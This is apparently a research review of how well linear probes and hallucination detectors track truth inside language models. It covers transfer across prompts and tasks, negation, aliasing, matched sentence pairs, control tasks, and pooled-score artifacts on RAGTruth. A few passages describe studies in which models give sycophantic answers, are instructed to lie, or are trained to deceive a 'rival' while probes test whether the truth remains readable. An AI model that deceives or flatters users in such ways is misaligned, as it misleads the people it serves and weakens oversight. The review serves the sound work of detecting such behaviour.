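Their best evidence for a more general signal comes from the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and their "smaller than" versions were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary. The two tasks have almost no wording in common, so a shared template can't explain the result.

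Marks and Tegmark plotted each model's hidden states for the number comparisons. In the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, the statements grouped by surface features such as the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". They separated in the same direction for both comparisons only in the 70-billion-parameter model.

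Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the directions affect a model's output. They added a probe's direction to the hidden states of false statements and measured how far the output shifted towards "true", where 0 means no shift and 1 means the same output as for true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction from the city statements scored 0.77. A direction from the likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, although it predicted truth poorly. The test used affirmative Spanish statements, for which truth and probability almost coincide, so it was hardly able to distinguish the two directions.

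### Nine tasks and two prompt templates

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined changes of wording more systematically in four models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used six factual tasks and three arithmetic ones:

| Task | What the statement requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | One fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
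| F1 | One fact and a negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2 | Two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. (shortened) |
| F3 | Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4 | Counting over five cities | Exactly 2 of these five cities are in Germany. (shortened) |
| F5 | Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these six cities are in Germany and 1 in Greece. (shortened) |
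| A1 | One arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

They trained a separate linear probe at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model they report in most detail, the F0 probe was almost perfect on F0 from layer 4 onwards. On the negated statements of F1, its AUROC was about 0 between layers 4 and 10, meaning it ranked nearly every pair backwards. From the middle layers onwards, it worked on both. A researcher who checked only F0 could therefore pick an early layer where the probe detects something like association instead of truth.

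Poulis and colleagues then compared two prompt templates. The no-prompt template contains only the statement, while the ask-correct template puts "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. Although the facts were the same, the directions that the probes learned from the two templates were almost at right angles for F0 to F2. For the counting and arithmetic tasks, the directions were more similar in the last layers.

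Probes trained without a prompt also did worse on the ask-correct template. AUROC fell sharply at particular layers for F0 and F1, and the drop was consistently large for the counting tasks. It was smaller for arithmetic, where the largest drop was for A1 at layer 12, but that probe's AUROC was only about 0.65 even without a prompt.

Control experiments by Poulis and colleagues suggest that the word "Answer" causes much of the change in direction, which they attribute to the instruction to assess correctness. When they kept the question but removed "Answer:", the direction was again close to the one found with no prompt. Replacing the colon with a full stop made little difference. Templates that kept "Answer:" but began with an irrelevant sentence, such as "Green table running bright", also changed the direction, though less than a question about correctness did. A likely reason is that "Answer:"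 puts the last token after the statement, where the model is about to generate a reply.

Different wordings of the question gave closely aligned probes, so moving from a bare statement to a question matters more than the question's exact phrasing. Closed-book prompts often end with an answer cue, so a probe trained on bare statements may not work on them.

Asking about correctness sometimes improved transfer between tasks. At layer 25, the A1 probe had an average AUROC of 0.96 on F0 to F2 without a prompt and 1.00 with one. Transfer to harder tasks remained poor under every template. A probe trained on F3 scored 0.57 on F4, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on F4. Transfer first became poor with lists of three cities, probably because a model can handle two cities by checking each one, without counting. The harder statements are also longer, which may contribute.

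### Why the angle can mislead

Two probes can point in almost perpendicular directions and still rank statements identically. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, and only the first varies between statements. One probe has the weights (1, 10, 0) and the other (1, 0, 10). The cosine of the angle between them is 1/101, or about 0.01, so the angle is about 89.4 degrees. But the second and third numbers never change, so they only add a constant to each probe's scores and don't affect the ranking.

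Real hidden states come fairly close to this. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, report that their data vary meaningfully in fewer than 100 directions of an 8,192-dimensional space. They therefore use the Mahalanobis cosine, which gives more weight to directions in which the test data vary a lot:

cos = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

Here, w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. In the example above, this cosine is exactly 1. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, it explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred from one dataset to another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

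The right angles Poulis and colleagues found are therefore weak evidence that the probes measure different things. The drop in AUROC is much stronger evidence, because it shows that the rankings changed.

### Typos, translation and unusual word order

A probe can fail on new wording because it learned the wrong feature or because the model no longer separates true statements from false ones. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied the second possibility by training new probes on each altered version of their data instead of reusing old ones. They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, including Azaria and Mitchell's statements, TruthfulQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

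The researchers added typos and stray punctuation to the statements, inserted negations, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar each altered statement was to the model. For the OLMo models, whose training text is public, perplexity was closely related to how often the phrases in a statement occur in that text.

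On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, Llama-3.1-8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 under all three methods: a linear probe, a neural network, and the probability the model gives to "true" when asked. All three got worse as perplexity rose. The decline was about as steep for MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, so ignorance of the facts can't explain it.

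Haller and colleagues' explanation does not easily account for translation, which reduced AUROC without measurably raising perplexity. Familiarity, at least as measured by perplexity, therefore explains only part of the drop. A lower AUROC also does not always mean that the model's knowledge is fragile. Heavy typos can make a name unreadable, and Haller and colleagues selected the correctly answered questions before altering them, so the model might no longer have understood some of them.

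The evidence that larger models are more robust is mixed. Haller and colleagues summarise each decline as the slope of AUROC against perplexity. With the neural-network probe, the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, had the steepest slope (−1.53), and the small Gemma-3-4B had the flattest (−0.07). When they used the probability of "true" instead, larger Llama models did slightly better. Larger models also have longer hidden states, which give a probe more weights to fit to the same number of examples, so the probe may be partly responsible for the 70B model's steep slope.

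The slopes are also hard to compare. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but if both variables were standardised, a regression with one predictor couldn't give a slope below −1. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, the neural-network slope is −1.76 in one analysis and −0.53 in another. The ranking of models is not convincing, but the general decline is, because it appears across methods, datasets and models.

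Negation had no effect on the retrained neural-network probe. Haller and colleagues conclude that the failure Levinstein and Herrmann observed came from the trained probe, not from the model's representations. The result shows that a retrained probe can separate true from false negated statements, but it may still be relying on the association between subject and answer. If every statement in the new dataset is negated, a strong association indicates a false statement, and a retrained probe only has to reverse its weights. A test of whether the probe detects truth needs one set of weights that works for both affirmative and negated statements.

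### Transfer from statements to questions

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, ran that test with eight Llama models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions of the same facts. The number of topics on which the probes succeeded rose with the capability of the model:

| Models | Topics with successful transfer |
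|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes, and that weaker models don't represent truth consistently. This is plausible, but they generously count any AUROC above 0.5 as success. They also probe each model at only one layer, which for Llama-3.1-8B was layer 12. Poulis and colleagues found that at this layer, a direction that reverses under negation was still about as strong as one that doesn't. A few layers later, the one that doesn't reverse was clearly stronger. Some of the failures may therefore come from probing too early a layer.

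Their results on question answering are more impressive. They trained probes on simple statements and tested them with Llama-3.1-8B on 50 questions from each MMLU subject, pairing each question with its right answer and one wrong answer. The probes did better than chance and beat most probes trained on MMLU itself. Solved examples in the prompt usually helped, even when not all of them were correct.

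The pairing rules out question difficulty as an explanation, and the probes couldn't have learned the style of MMLU's right answers because they were trained only on statements such as those about cities and chemical symbols. Bao and colleagues also trained probes on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. Those probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for probes on the trained model, so the trained model's probes depend on something it learned from its training text.

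The practical gain was smaller. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B on a set of TriviaQA questions, and 55.29% were right. The probe accepted 80.26% of the answers, and 64.06% of those were right. That means it kept about 93% of the right answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones. Part of the improvement in accuracy could come from rejecting answers to hard questions.

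### General and domain-specific directions together

Ying and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. They argue that a model has some directions that indicate truth in many domains and others that do so in only one, so a probe trained on a single domain may pick up a mixture of both. Most of their experiments use Llama-3.3-70B, but they found a similar pattern of transfer in Llama-3.1-8B.

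The researchers collected five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. Gemini-3-Pro wrote four of the five sets, so those four could share a stylistic quirk that reveals the label. But the ethical statements came from an existing dataset, and transfer to and from them was also good.

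The probes failed almost completely on two other tests, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The first tested sycophancy. After the model answered a question, a user who claimed expertise favored a different answer, and Ying and colleagues recorded whether the model switched. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because they broke that instruction. A probe trained on these reversed labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance.

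When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did well on each of them. They take this as evidence of a general direction that training on single domains fails to find. But every domain in the test was also in the training data, so the result doesn't show that the probe would work on a new one. The probe might combine several narrow signals, a possibility Ying and colleagues also raise.

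Their evidence for domain-specific directions is more direct. They found the directions that worked in every domain, removed them from the hidden states, and trained new probes on what remained. The new probes were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere. They also altered Llama-3.1-8B's activations along both kinds of direction. Most of the domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers on SimpleQA, while the general one slightly reduced it.

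Training a base model into an assistant may also change how widely a probe transfers. In the base versions of both Llama models, probes trained on ordinary statements detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74. In the assistant versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. A researcher who fits a probe on a base model therefore needs to test it again on the assistant.

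### Perfect aliasing in a two-by-two table

In some datasets, truth and another label agree on every example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 500 ally trials, half with each bit:

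| | Prescribed answer is 0 | Prescribed answer is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **True bit is 0** | 250 | 0 |
| **True bit is 1** | 0 | 250 |

The researcher labels the trials by the true bit to train a probe for it, but labelling them by the prescribed answer would give the same 500 labels. Any training procedure would receive the same inputs and targets, so it would produce the same probe, with the same accuracy on held-out ally trials. No analysis of these examples alone can show which label the probe tracks. More ally trials wouldn't help, because they would all fall in the two cells that already contain trials.

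Rival trials fall in the two empty cells, where the prescribed answer is the opposite of the true bit. AUROC measures how often the probe scores a positive example above a negative one, so swapping the labels reverses every comparison. The probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer on these trials is therefore exactly 1 minus its AUROC for the true bit. An AUROC near 0 for the true bit is the same result as an AUROC near 1 for the prescribed answer, so it isn't evidence that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

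Jayabahu addressed this by including both ally and rival trials in the training data. With 250 trials in each of the four cells, the prescribed answer matched the true bit exactly half the time, so a probe that relied only on the prescribed answer would have an AUROC of 0.5. Jayabahu also changed which letters stood for 0 and 1 from trial to trial, so that a probe couldn't succeed by predicting which letter the model was about to write.

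Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it gave a false answer on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, probes trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000, so the bit was still present in the hidden states. These probes also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the labels.

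Aliasing doesn't determine whether a probe will track truth on rival trials. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, and their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials. In another experiment, Jayabahu tested instructed Llama-3.1-8B with different system prompts. For one prompt, a probe trained on that prompt and a probe trained on a reference prompt were both perfect on held-out ally trials. On the same set of rival trials, the first scored 0.080 and the second scored 0.986. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting results from one fixed probe alongside those from retrained probes when comparing prompts or models.

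In the main game, the prompt states the bit, so a probe could be reading a copy of the prompt instead of anything the model worked out. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on ally and rival trials was at chance up to layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and reached 1.000 in later layers. When Jayabahu trained it on two templates and tested it on two others, it scored between 0.93 and 0.98 from layer 28 onwards. These templates all required the same comparison, so the test gives little evidence about whether the probe would transfer to other kinds of knowledge.

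The same table applies to a closed-book benchmark in which all true statements use one template and all false statements use another. With "template" in place of "prescribed answer", the two off-diagonal cells are again empty. A few exceptions make truth and template distinguishable in principle but leave a strong shortcut. If 5% of the true statements and 5% of the false ones use the other template, a detector that uses only the template still has an AUROC of 0.95. Matched pairs fill all four cells equally.

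Even then, the remedy separates truth only from the labels that a researcher thought to vary. Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial statements, so nearly everything true in their datasets is also widely believed, and they acknowledge that they can't distinguish the two. Adding negations doesn't help, because people who believe that Paris is in France also reject the claim that it isn't. To separate truth from common belief, a researcher would need false statements that many people believe and true ones that many people reject, the kind of material TruthfulQA collects.

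## Matched sentence pairs in a 1.5-billion-parameter model

The two sentences in a matched pair share a subject and a template, but only one is true, so a detector has fewer shortcuts than in most of the datasets discussed so far. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) bases a detection method on such pairs, including "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." The paper, a preprint by one independent researcher, covers 14 small models, but the results below come from Qwen2.5-1.5B unless stated otherwise.

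### What subtraction cancels

Vicidomini runs both sentences through the model, records the hidden state at the last token of each, and subtracts the false sentence's state from the true one's. Suppose a hidden state had three numbers instead of 1,536, and a second pair gave a right and a wrong chemical symbol for gold:

| Pair | True sentence | False sentence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | (4, 1, 2) | (4, 0, −1) | (0, 1, 3) |
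| Gold | (−2, 5, 1) | (−2, 6, −2) | (0, −1, 3) |

The first number depends only on the subject and template, so it disappears. The second depends on the particular words and changes in opposite directions in the two pairs, while the third changes in the same direction in both. In a real model the cancellation is only approximate, because a word's effect on the hidden state can depend on the subject.

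The next step uses singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard matrix method, to find the direction along which the sum of squared differences is largest. Here the third number contributes 3² + 3² = 18 and the second only 1² + 1² = 2, so the direction is (0, 0, 1). Swapping the labels within a pair would change the sign of its difference but not the square, so Vicidomini needs the labels only to decide which end of the direction means "true" and to measure the result.

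Each sentence gets its own score from its position along the direction, without the subtraction. With 45 pairs, the AUROC is based on 2,025 comparisons. Only 45 of these are within a pair, and subjects and templates can still affect the other 1,980.

### The full stop and the embedding layer

Every sentence ends with a full stop, so the last token is always the same. Without it, the last tokens would be "star" and "planet", and the subtraction would mix any signal about truth with the difference between those two words.

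The embedding layer provides a check because it only looks up a fixed vector for each token. The full stop has the same vector in every sentence, so all the scores tie and AUROC is exactly 0.5. Without the full stop, AUROC averaged 0.534 across six models. Removing the full stop had a larger effect on later layers, where the average gap between the single direction and a full linear probe shrank from 0.094 to 0.016. Vicidomini explains that the single direction was picking up the identity of the final word.

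The check can catch mistakes in the code or in how the sentences were built, but it provides little evidence about later layers. It passes automatically when the last tokens are identical, and the next layer can already copy information about "planet" into the state at the full stop.

### Pair-level folds and shuffled labels

To test the direction on new facts, Vicidomini divides the pairs into five groups, or folds, finds the direction on four and tests it on the fifth, repeating until each fold has been the test set. Both sentences in a pair stay in the same fold, so a probe is never trained on "The Sun is a star" and then tested on its false partner.

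This split keeps each fact on one side, but the same templates and answer words can appear on both. Two CounterFact pairs about people's native languages can fall on opposite sides, so a probe could learn which languages are usually the right answer. Vicidomini doesn't report a separate text-only baseline. The nearest equivalent is the 0.534 from the embeddings of the final words, which suggests a weak signal but comes from a single direction rather than a trained classifier.

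Choosing the best layer can also inflate a score. Researchers can read the hidden state of Qwen2.5-1.5B at 29 places, and the best of 29 scores will usually exceed 0.5 by chance. To measure this effect, Vicidomini randomly swaps the true and false labels within pairs, repeats the whole procedure, including the search for the best layer, and records the highest AUROC. On 45 familiar facts, 200 such runs averaged 0.588, and 95% of them scored below about 0.664, so 0.5 is too low a baseline for the real result.

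None of the 200 shuffled runs reached the real score of 0.938, so the estimated p-value is (1 + 0)/(200 + 1), or about 0.005. The ones are added so that a finite number of runs can't give a p-value of zero. The 0.938 may still be slightly too high, because the paper describes the best layer both as chosen on the training folds and as the one with the highest held-out score. If the layer was chosen by held-out score, the significance test is still valid, but some of the 0.938 is due to luck.

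Label shuffling rules out chance as the explanation for a high score, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts. If true sentences tended to contain more common words than false ones, a detector of word frequency would score high with the real labels and low with shuffled ones, just as a detector of truth would.

### Familiar facts, CounterFact and negation

At layer 16, the AUROC values were as follows:

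| Statements | Pairs | Single direction | Full linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The familiar facts include capitals, chemical symbols, authors and currencies. Vicidomini says the model can reproduce them, but describes only an informal check on a few prompts. The model also continued 200 CounterFact prompts for up to eight tokens, choosing the most probable token each time, and produced the right answer for 64 (32%). This is a lower bound on the share of these facts the model has learned, because it may continue a sentence in another way even when it has learned the fact.

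Vicidomini argues that truth lies mostly along one direction when a model knows the facts and is more spread out when it doesn't. The first two rows are weak evidence for this. Their gaps differ by only 0.011, and the paper puts the sampling error of a single AUROC at about 0.022 for 250 pairs. (A gap between two scores on the same pairs should have a smaller error, but the first row has only 45 pairs.)

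The paper also claims that within each model family, the gap shrinks as the share of known facts rises, but its table contradicts this. For the two Granite models, the share rises from 26% to 34% while the gap grows from 0.144 to 0.150. Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version have about the same share of known facts, but their gaps are 0.098 and 0.007. The single direction's score tracks the share of known facts more closely, at least among the five Qwen models, where it rises steadily from 0.705 for the model that completed 28% of the prompts to 0.844 for the one that completed 40%.

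Negation reverses the single direction, much as it reversed the early probes. The direction, found on affirmative statements at layer 14, scored 0.981 on new affirmative facts but 0.079 on negated ones.

### Why the mixed set scores lower

Recognising which dataset a sentence came from doesn't help a detector on the mixed set, because each dataset is half true and half false. But pooling matched pairs can make a detector look worse. The single direction scored 0.638 on the mixture, lower than on CounterFact (0.792) or TruthfulQA (0.656) alone.

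Vicidomini's explanation is that the truth direction varies with the kind of fact, so no single direction fits every kind well, while a full probe can combine several. Some evidence supports this. When Vicidomini fitted a separate direction to each relation, the one for continents pointed the opposite way from those for languages, although that analysis used sentences without the final full stop.

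A difference in average scores between the two datasets would have the same effect. In the three-number example, the true Sun sentence scores 2 and the false one scores −1. Suppose the true and false sentences in a pair from another dataset score 6 and 3. The true sentence scores higher within each pair, but the true Sun sentence scores lower than the false sentence from the other dataset. The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.75, although it would be 1 in each dataset alone. A full probe can use other directions to distinguish the datasets and correct for the difference. Comparing only sentences from the same dataset would show how much of the 0.203 gap comes from this difference.

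TruthfulQA's style could also widen the gap. Its true and false answers usually differ by more than one word, and a full probe can use differences such as an opening negation more easily than a single direction can. Determining how much of the gap comes from pooling would require the full probe's score on TruthfulQA alone.

### Plausible falsehoods

Matching does not control for sentence likelihood, which closely tracked truth in Marks and Tegmark's affirmative statements. If the pairs use only facts that the model completes correctly, the true sentence is also the more likely one in almost every pair. In tests on models with at least 27 billion parameters, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many existing probes strongly track confounders such as response likelihood. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds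 that a probe trained on plain true and false statements may respond to a property other than truth when a falsehood sounds plausible.

*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* tested this with more plausible false statements. Azaria and Mitchell had created most of theirs by inserting random wrong values, which produced sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". The later study tried every alternative value in the template and used the model under test to measure the perplexity of each resulting sentence. It kept a fact only if the true sentence was among the most probable 10% of candidates, and drew the false sentence from those whose perplexity was less than 10% above the true one's.

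On five topics, the accuracy of the layer-16 probe for Llama-2-7B fell from 83% on the original statements to 74% on the plausible ones. Training on plausible statements raised the second figure to 77%. Accuracy fell most for animals, from 79% to 58%, though that set had only 116 sentences. The probe's original accuracy evidently depended partly on absurd falsehoods. The probe also used more than likelihood, since the new false statements often had lower perplexity than the true ones.

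### Words that go together

The same study found that models favour some combinations of template and answer whatever the subject. A benchmark builder can balance this by adding "Mars is a planet" and "Mars is a star", so that each word appears once in a true sentence and once in a false one. The link between "Sun" and "star" remains, and separating it from truth takes negation:

| | With "star" | With "planet" |
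|---|---|---|
| **Affirmative** | The Sun is a star. (true) | The Sun is a planet. (false) |
| **Negated** | The Sun is not a star. (false) | The Sun is not a planet. (true) |

Vicidomini applied SVD to a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs. The main direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity direction, but only 0.157 with a general truth direction. The paper defines the polarity direction as the left column of this table minus the right column, so it separates sentences that contain the associated word from those that don't, whether they are true or false. The largest consistent difference between the matched sentences therefore reflected association more than truth.

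Vicidomini also found a signal for truth. The general direction counts each column once for truth and once against, so the association cancels out. This direction scored 0.954 on negated facts not used to find it.

### Judging a sentence and answering a question

A probe on matched pairs scores sentences that someone else wrote, so it does not test whether the model can produce the answer itself, as a closed-book question does. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports cases in which a model ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate but never produced it in 1,000 attempts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) similarly found that, when questions reversed a fact, models could recognise answers they failed to generate.

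The CounterFact results may contain such cases. Suppose a probe ranked the true sentences highest and their false partners lowest for the 32% of facts the model knows, and guessed about the rest. It would be guessing when it compared a true sentence with a false one only if both were about unknown facts, which happens in 0.68 × 0.68, or 46%, of comparisons. Its AUROC would be 1 − 0.46/2 = 0.77. The single direction scored slightly higher than this, and the full probe scored clearly higher, at 0.854. This may be because the model recognises facts it can't complete, the 32% is too low, or the probe is using plausibility.

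Probes also do much worse on answers that the model wrote itself. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* sampled ten answers each to a set of TriviaQA questions and kept the questions that the model got right about half the time. Probes trained on these answers were then tested on questions from a quiz website left out of training, where their average accuracy at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B was 59%. This figure is low partly because the selection removes question difficulty as a cue, much as within-question tests do. The chat format alone need not be an obstacle. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that, for Qwen3-8B, a probe trained on plain statements reached an AUROC of 0.99 on similar statements in a chat template.

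### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test of whether a probe can exploit the identity of a word. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict these labels in new sentences only if it has memorised which label goes with which word. Label shuffling can't test this because it assigns labels separately for every example, so the probe can't learn anything that carries over to the test set.

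They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network is much better at memorising words, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of grammar in the hidden states.

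For matched pairs, a researcher could give "star", "planet" and every other answer word a random label and train a probe to predict that label from the state at the full stop. A high score on new sentences would show that the word's identity had reached that position, which the embedding-layer check can't detect. Researchers can use the same control for any recurring feature. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels to positions in a chain of reasoning, because position helps to predict the real label. In a second control, it shuffles the real labels within each position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the second control's by an average of 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B, so the real probes used more than position.

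A high control score doesn't necessarily mean that the probe is too powerful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a method that seemed to learn little on its own still reached 74.48% on a control task, and suggested that the hidden states had supplied useful information. A high score would still be a warning for a truth benchmark, because information about words is available to the detector wherever it comes from. But a control task measures only what a probe can learn from random labels, not what it used to predict the real ones. Testing that requires statements for which likelihood or association would predict the wrong answer, much like Namjoo and colleagues' reversed questions.

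## RAGTruth: a pooled score higher than the score on any task

This report includes RAGTruth because published results on it show how prompt families can raise a detector's pooled score even when the detector does poorly within each family. RAGTruth is not a closed-book benchmark, since every prompt supplies documents for the model to use. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave 2,965 prompts to six models and collected 17,790 responses. The prompts cover three tasks: answering everyday questions from retrieved passages, summarising news stories, and describing a restaurant or bar from a database record and customer reviews.

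Two annotators checked each response and marked every claim that the documents contradicted or didn't support. In one description, Llama-2-7B mentioned free wifi, although the record showed there was none. An unsupported claim counts as a hallucination even if it is true, so the labels measure faithfulness to the documents rather than truth. The annotators found hallucinations in 68.6% of the descriptions, 29.1% of the answers and 29.8% of the summaries.

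### Where ReDeEP's 0.73 comes from

*ReDeEP* (2024) introduced a detector of the same name. It measures how much a model attends to the documents and how much its internal layers add from what it learned in training. A response is suspicious if the first is low and the second is high. The original evaluation pooled the three RAGTruth tasks. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, scored them separately and got these AUROC values:

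| Model | Descriptions | Answers | Summaries | Pooled | Task-only baseline, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 | 0.712 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.534 | 0.818 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.753 | 0.728 |

For all three models, the pooled score is higher than the score on any single task. The baseline in the last column predicts a hallucination for every description and for nothing else, yet it comes within 0.03 of ReDeEP each time. (For Llama-3-8B, another table in the paper gives the baseline as 0.708.)

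The published precision and recall are enough to reconstruct the Llama-2-7B result. The test set has 150 responses per task, with hallucinations in 123 descriptions, 52 answers and 51 summaries. The 226 hallucinated and 224 supported responses form 50,624 pairs of one hallucinated and one supported response. Only 13,466 of these pairs (27%) are within a task, and ReDeEP ranks about 55% of them correctly. To reach its pooled score of 0.732, it must rank about 80% of the pairs that span two tasks correctly.

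A preference for flagging descriptions would be enough to do this. Suppose ReDeEP gave every description a higher risk score than every answer or summary:

| Pair | Number of pairs | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses from the same task | 13,466 | 7,465 (from the scores above) |
| Hallucinated description, supported answer or summary | 24,231 | 24,231 |
| Hallucinated answer or summary, supported description | 2,781 | 0 |
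| One answer and one summary | 10,146 | 5,381 (53%) |

The total is 37,077, which gives the published AUROC of 0.732. Only the first row comes from published task scores, and 53% is the value that makes the total match. The true breakdown may differ, but reaching the pooled score requires hardly any ability to compare responses fairly.

The task-only baseline follows from the earlier formula for family-only AUROC. Descriptions make up 123/226 of the hallucinated responses and 27/224 of the supported ones, so the result is ½ + (0.544 − 0.121)/2 = 0.712, which matches the published value. On the same responses, SAPLMA scored 0.704 and a probe trained to predict semantic entropy scored 0.714. A probe can easily identify the task, because the database records are in JSON. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise the JSON prompts from the last token's hidden state, and it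 made no mistakes.

They conclude that most of ReDeEP's performance comes from the difference between tasks. The evidence is convincing for the pooled scores, but ReDeEP may still detect some hallucinations within individual tasks, since it scores about 0.65 or more on two of the three for Llama-2-13B. Its score of 0.395 on Llama-2-7B's descriptions could be chance, because only 27 of those descriptions had no hallucination and the standard error is about 0.06.

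The same effect could be larger in a closed-book benchmark with many relations. With 24 relations of equal size, as in a balanced version of EntityQuestions, at most 1 in 24 pairs (about 4%) would compare two answers about the same relation. Scoring each relation or task separately and averaging the scores avoids this problem. *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports both the score for each RAGTruth task and the average.

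### Moving a detector to another task or dataset

Dubanowska and colleagues also trained linear probes on one RAGTruth task and tested them on another, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.59 for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. These scores are weaker evidence against transfer than they seem, because the same probes scored only 0.47 to 0.65 on the task they were trained on. Dubanowska and colleagues had chosen the layer with the best pooled result, which may have favoured separating the tasks over separating hallucinated from supported responses.

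Transfer to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, gives a clearer result. When tested on SQuAD, a linear probe for Llama-2-7B scored 0.686 if trained on SQuAD and 0.514 if trained on RAGTruth. But the labels also differ in meaning, because Llama-3-70B labelled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers.

ReDeEP has settings that researchers tune for each dataset. On Dolly, another set of tasks with documents, it scored 0.622 for Llama-3-8B with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, it scored 0.723 with the Dolly settings, but this is no better than the task-only baseline, so it may only mean that descriptions still got higher risk scores.

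Some of the paper's comparisons between detectors are rough. Many of the probes' AUROC values are identical to their average recall over the two classes, which would happen if the researchers had computed AUROC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of continuous scores. Using verdicts usually makes a detector look worse.

### Why PARALLAX and Grounding Probes disagree

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method they tried on RAGTruth scored between 0.43 and 0.57. But their results table lists 0.39 for one detector and 0.78 for a probe that measures how much hidden states vary between sampled responses. The test set had only 100 responses, so a random detector's score would have a standard error of about 0.06. The scores from 0.39 to 0.57 are therefore compatible with chance, but the probe's 0.78 isn't.

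Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, report far better results. They give the documents, question and finished response to a separate model, the observer, which generates no text. They average its middle-layer hidden states over the response, reduce the average to 512 numbers and fit a linear probe. With four observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the probes reached a pooled AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894. Within each task, the AUROC was 0.861 to 0.880 on descriptions, 0.858 to 0.870 on answers and 0.770 to 0.838 on summaries.

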